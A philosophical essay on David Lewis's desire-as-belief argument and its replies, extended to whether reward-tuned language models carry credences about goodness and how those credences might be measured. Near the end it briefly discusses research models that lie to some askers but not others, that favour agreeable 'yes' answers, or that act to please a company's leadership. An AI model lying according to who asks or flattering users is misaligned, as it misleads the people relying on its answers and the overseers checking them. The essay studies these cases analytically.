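In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis uses decision theory to argue that desires can't in general be beliefs about goodness. He defends the Humean view that people are moved entirely by desire, and do what serves their desires according to their beliefs. He argues against the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as the agent believes it to be good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote his remark that this thesis is equivalent to speaking of states "being at once beliefs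 and desires", so his argument also applies to some besires, as such states are called.

Let $C$ be the agent's credence, let $V$ measure desire on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $A^\circ$ be the proposition that $A$ is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is

$$V(A)=C(A^\circ)$$

for every proposition $A$ and every rational credence function. Lewis adds a premise that later writers call invariance, which is that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is. Since the thesis also has to hold after the agent learns $A$, desire at that point equals $C(A^\circ\mid A)$. By invariance, it also equals the original $V(A)$, so

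$$C(A^\circ\mid A)=C(A^\circ)$$

The goodness of $A$ therefore has to be probabilistically independent of whether $A$ is true. An agent's credences could satisfy this condition at first, but ordinary learning can make them violate it.

Suppose you wonder whether your friend Anna will take a job abroad ($A$) and whether it would be good if she did ($A^\circ$). You give each a credence of 0.5 and consider them independent, so each of the four combinations has a credence of 0.25. Someone you trust then tells you that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the case where Anna stays and going would have been bad, so the other three cases now have a credence of one third each.

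Your credence that the move would be good is now 2/3, because it is good in two of the three remaining cases. But Anna goes in two of the three cases, and the move is good in only one of those, so your credence that it is good given that she goes is still 1/2. According to the thesis, you should now desire the move to degree 2/3. If you then hear that she has gone, your desire should fall to 1/2 according to the thesis, but stay at 2/3 according to invariance.

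Lewis concluded that the thesis is false, because he was unwilling to give up Bayesian updating. His original proof used more complicated algebra, and this simpler one comes from his 1996 sequel. Hájek and Pettit point out that a weaker thesis, on which desire is only proportional or close to the belief in goodness, has the same problem, because updating can make the two quantities very different.

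### Which premise to give up

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the relevant belief should be conditional, with $V(A)=C(A^\circ\mid A)$. In the example, this conditional credence stays at 1/2 throughout. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Lewis regarded Price's proposal as equivalent to a different thesis, "desire by necessity". On that thesis, desire is the credence that something objectively good happens, given $A$, which implies that equally informed rational agents with the same prior credences want the same things. Lewis didn't try to refute it, but Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

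Campbell argues that Lewis's original thesis already implies something like Price's. If Lewis's thesis is true, $C(A^\circ)$ must equal the credence that a good state of affairs obtains given $A$, so Lewis was wrong to treat $A$ and $A^\circ$ as logically independent. But this requires a proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence, and Lewis had argued in 1976 that no systematic rule can supply such propositions. Campbell answers that appealing to that result would be a different and more controversial argument. That is true, but Campbell's defense of the thesis then succeeds only if Lewis's 1976 result fails.

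Invariance has drawn the most direct criticism. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that it contradicts Jeffrey's decision theory, within which Lewis was working. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, so a proposition that is already certain has a value of zero because its truth is not news. Suppose Anna's going would be 2 units better than her staying. If each is 50% likely, the news that she is going has a value of 1. If she is 90% likely to go, the value falls to 0.2 because the news changes less, and it reaches zero once her going is certain.

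Lewis instead kept the value of each completely specified world fixed. The value of $A$ is then an average over the worlds in which $A$ is true, and learning $A$ doesn't change that average. The dispute is therefore partly about what should stay fixed when beliefs change, and uses of the word "desire" may not all require the same choice.

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) keeps invariance but restricts the thesis to propositions about facts. It describes each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and gives an agent independent credences about the two. Learning a fact therefore never changes the agent's beliefs about value, and the thesis and invariance both still hold after the update. In Anna's case, the evidence was that she would go or that going would be good, which mixes a fact with a value. Bradley and List accept that such evidence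 can connect truth with goodness, but they argue that invariance is then implausible, because hearing that she has gone gives you a reason to reconsider whether going is good.

Hájek and Pettit instead let the meaning of "good" vary. If "this is good" means "I approve of this", it expresses a different proposition when the speaker's attitudes change. Lewis's proof assumes that $A^\circ$ stays the same while credences change, so it no longer applies. One problem is that two people who disagree about whether something is good seem to report their own attitudes without contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume they have similar minds, a difference in attitudes is a sign that somebody has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss. Lewis had foreseen that $A^\circ$ could be allowed to vary, but he considered this too easy to count as a success, since we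 could always find some proposition with the right credence and call it $A^\circ$.

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek strengthened Lewis's result but also suggested three ways to avoid it. An opponent of Hume could adopt a version of causal decision theory, say that the proof covers only extremely idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express their view.

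A simpler problem is that goodness comes in degrees. Someone may be certain that saving one life and saving a hundred are both good, yet want the second much more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore proposes that a rational person desires something in proportion to its expected goodness. He argues that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this thesis, which is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen's result also applies to Broome's thesis, so the matter is still open.

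### Does the theorem apply to tuned models?

RLVR is the most favourable case for desire as belief. Let $A$ be the proposition that the model gives a certain answer, and let $A^\circ$ be the proposition that the answer is correct. The expected reward from giving the answer is then the probability that it is correct. If expected reward counts as desire, Lewis's equation holds because the developer chose a reward that makes it hold.

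The premise that $A^\circ$ stays fixed also holds, because the grader's standard doesn't depend on the model's credences. So Hájek and Pettit's escape isn't available here, though it might be when developers retrain the reward model along with the policy, as in PRIME.

Goodness and action are independent in the way the theorem requires, because writing "Canberra" doesn't affect whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. In Anna's case, the contradiction came from learning that at least one of $A$ and $A^\circ$ was true. During training, by contrast, the model gives an answer and the grader then passes or fails it, so $C(A^\circ)$ and $C(A^\circ\mid A)$ either both become 1 or both become 0 for that question. These updates don't produce the contradiction.

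Independence can fail if the model treats its own answer as evidence, as in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example. The remedy in that example is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which is also the idea behind many versions of causal decision theory.

The theorem also assumes that an agent assigns values to all propositions and values an uncertain prospect by averaging over its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. A KL-regularised model's soft values aren't averages of this kind, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to them. In the earlier two-step example, the average reward after token Y was 0.88 under the tuned policy, but the soft value was 0.72 because of the KL penalty.

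So the theorem is not a good reason to reject the idea that log-ratios carry credences about goodness. But the idea is more plausible for a correctness reward than for most other rewards. Suppose one answer always earns 0.3 for its pleasant tone, and another has a 30% chance of earning 1 for being correct. Both have an expected reward of 0.3, and tuning treats them alike, but only the second 0.3 is a credence that the answer is good. Broome's expected goodness covers both cases, so it better describes what the log-ratio measures, provided we assume that the grader's rewards measure goodness.

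### Credences in language models

Philosophers who write about language models mostly ask whether the models have credences at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that the existence of these credences is plausible but unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring them may be unreliable. They point out that a probe can predict whether statements are true without detecting beliefs. If the strength of a model's desires about the statements correlated with their truth, the probe could be detecting those desires instead. Jayabahu's experiment later showed a similar problem, in which a probe followed the rewarded answer instead of the true one.

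Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, whereas the states of a base model are defective only if they predict text badly. By this standard, a base model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.8 in the earlier coin example makes no mistake, although the true chance is 0.6. They conclude that base models generally don't have beliefs, but that tuning can change this if it rewards truthfulness, because truth then becomes part of what the model's states are for.

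They propose measuring the strength of a belief with the Minimal Assent Connection. A researcher asks the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, $as(p)$, and all the ways of saying no, $ds(p)$. The credence is

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

If the answers meaning yes have a total probability of 0.54, those meaning no have 0.06, and the rest goes to refusals and other replies, the credence is 0.9.

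Keeling and Street consider the same formula, with single tokens, and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The result also depends on how the researcher words the question. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies so that they can check whether a model's hedging matches its credence. That is a reasonable aim, but the result still depends on the wording.

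On Hofweber and colleagues' account, reward-based tuning can give a model beliefs, but it also changes the probabilities that are supposed to measure them. Suppose the reference model answers only yes or no, and says yes to $p$ with probability 0.6 and to "not $p$" with probability 0.4. Tuning then adds a reward of 0.5 for answering yes to whatever the user asks, with $\beta=0.5$. The formula now gives $p$ a credence of 0.80 and "not $p$" a credence of 0.64.

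These add up to 1.44, so a researcher would notice that something was wrong. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the credences of a model tuned for truthfulness should obey the laws of probability, because for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Here the researcher can also correct the error by reversing the sign of the log-odds for "not $p$" and averaging the result with the log-odds for $p$. This cancels the preference for agreement and gives 0.6 again.

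However, coherent values can still misstate the model's confidence. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer, and $p$ has a 60% chance of being true, the formula gives 0.69 for $p$ and 0.31 for "not $p$". These add up to 1, but 0.69 overstates the model's confidence in $p$ because the reward is for accurate answers rather than accurate credences.

Keeling and Street's discussion of temperature has a similar problem. They suggest that 1 is the natural temperature for reading a model's confidence because it is normally the one used in training, which they describe as learning to predict the next word. After reward-based tuning, the probabilities at temperature 1 also depend on $\beta$, so they may no longer reflect only what the model has learned.

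Hofweber and colleagues limit their formula to "revealed" belief, which excludes models that lie. If the secret bit is 1, Jayabahu's model would presumably say so when an ally asks and deny it when a rival asks. Applied to this model, the formula would assign opposite credences in the two conversations, even though a probe recovers the same bit in both.

Other accounts draw on more than a single answer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. They emphasise that on this view even very simple creatures can have attitudes, and that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. But many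 combinations of credence and utility fit a tuned model's answers equally well, so an interpretationist would need behaviour across many situations and some principle for choosing between the combinations that remain.

Philosophers also disagree about whether language models respond to evidence at all. Stone reports that Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar, in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, argue that ChatGPT cannot think because thinking requires responding rationally to evidence, which ChatGPT does not do. Hofweber and colleagues regard fine-tuning as an external change to the model, comparable to editing its beliefs directly, rather than a rational update.

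Højmark and colleagues' results complicate both positions. Their model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned about a European law through fine-tuning and changed how it wrote code because it inferred what the leadership must want. This is easier to explain with a belief that changed and a desire that didn't than with a single state that was both.
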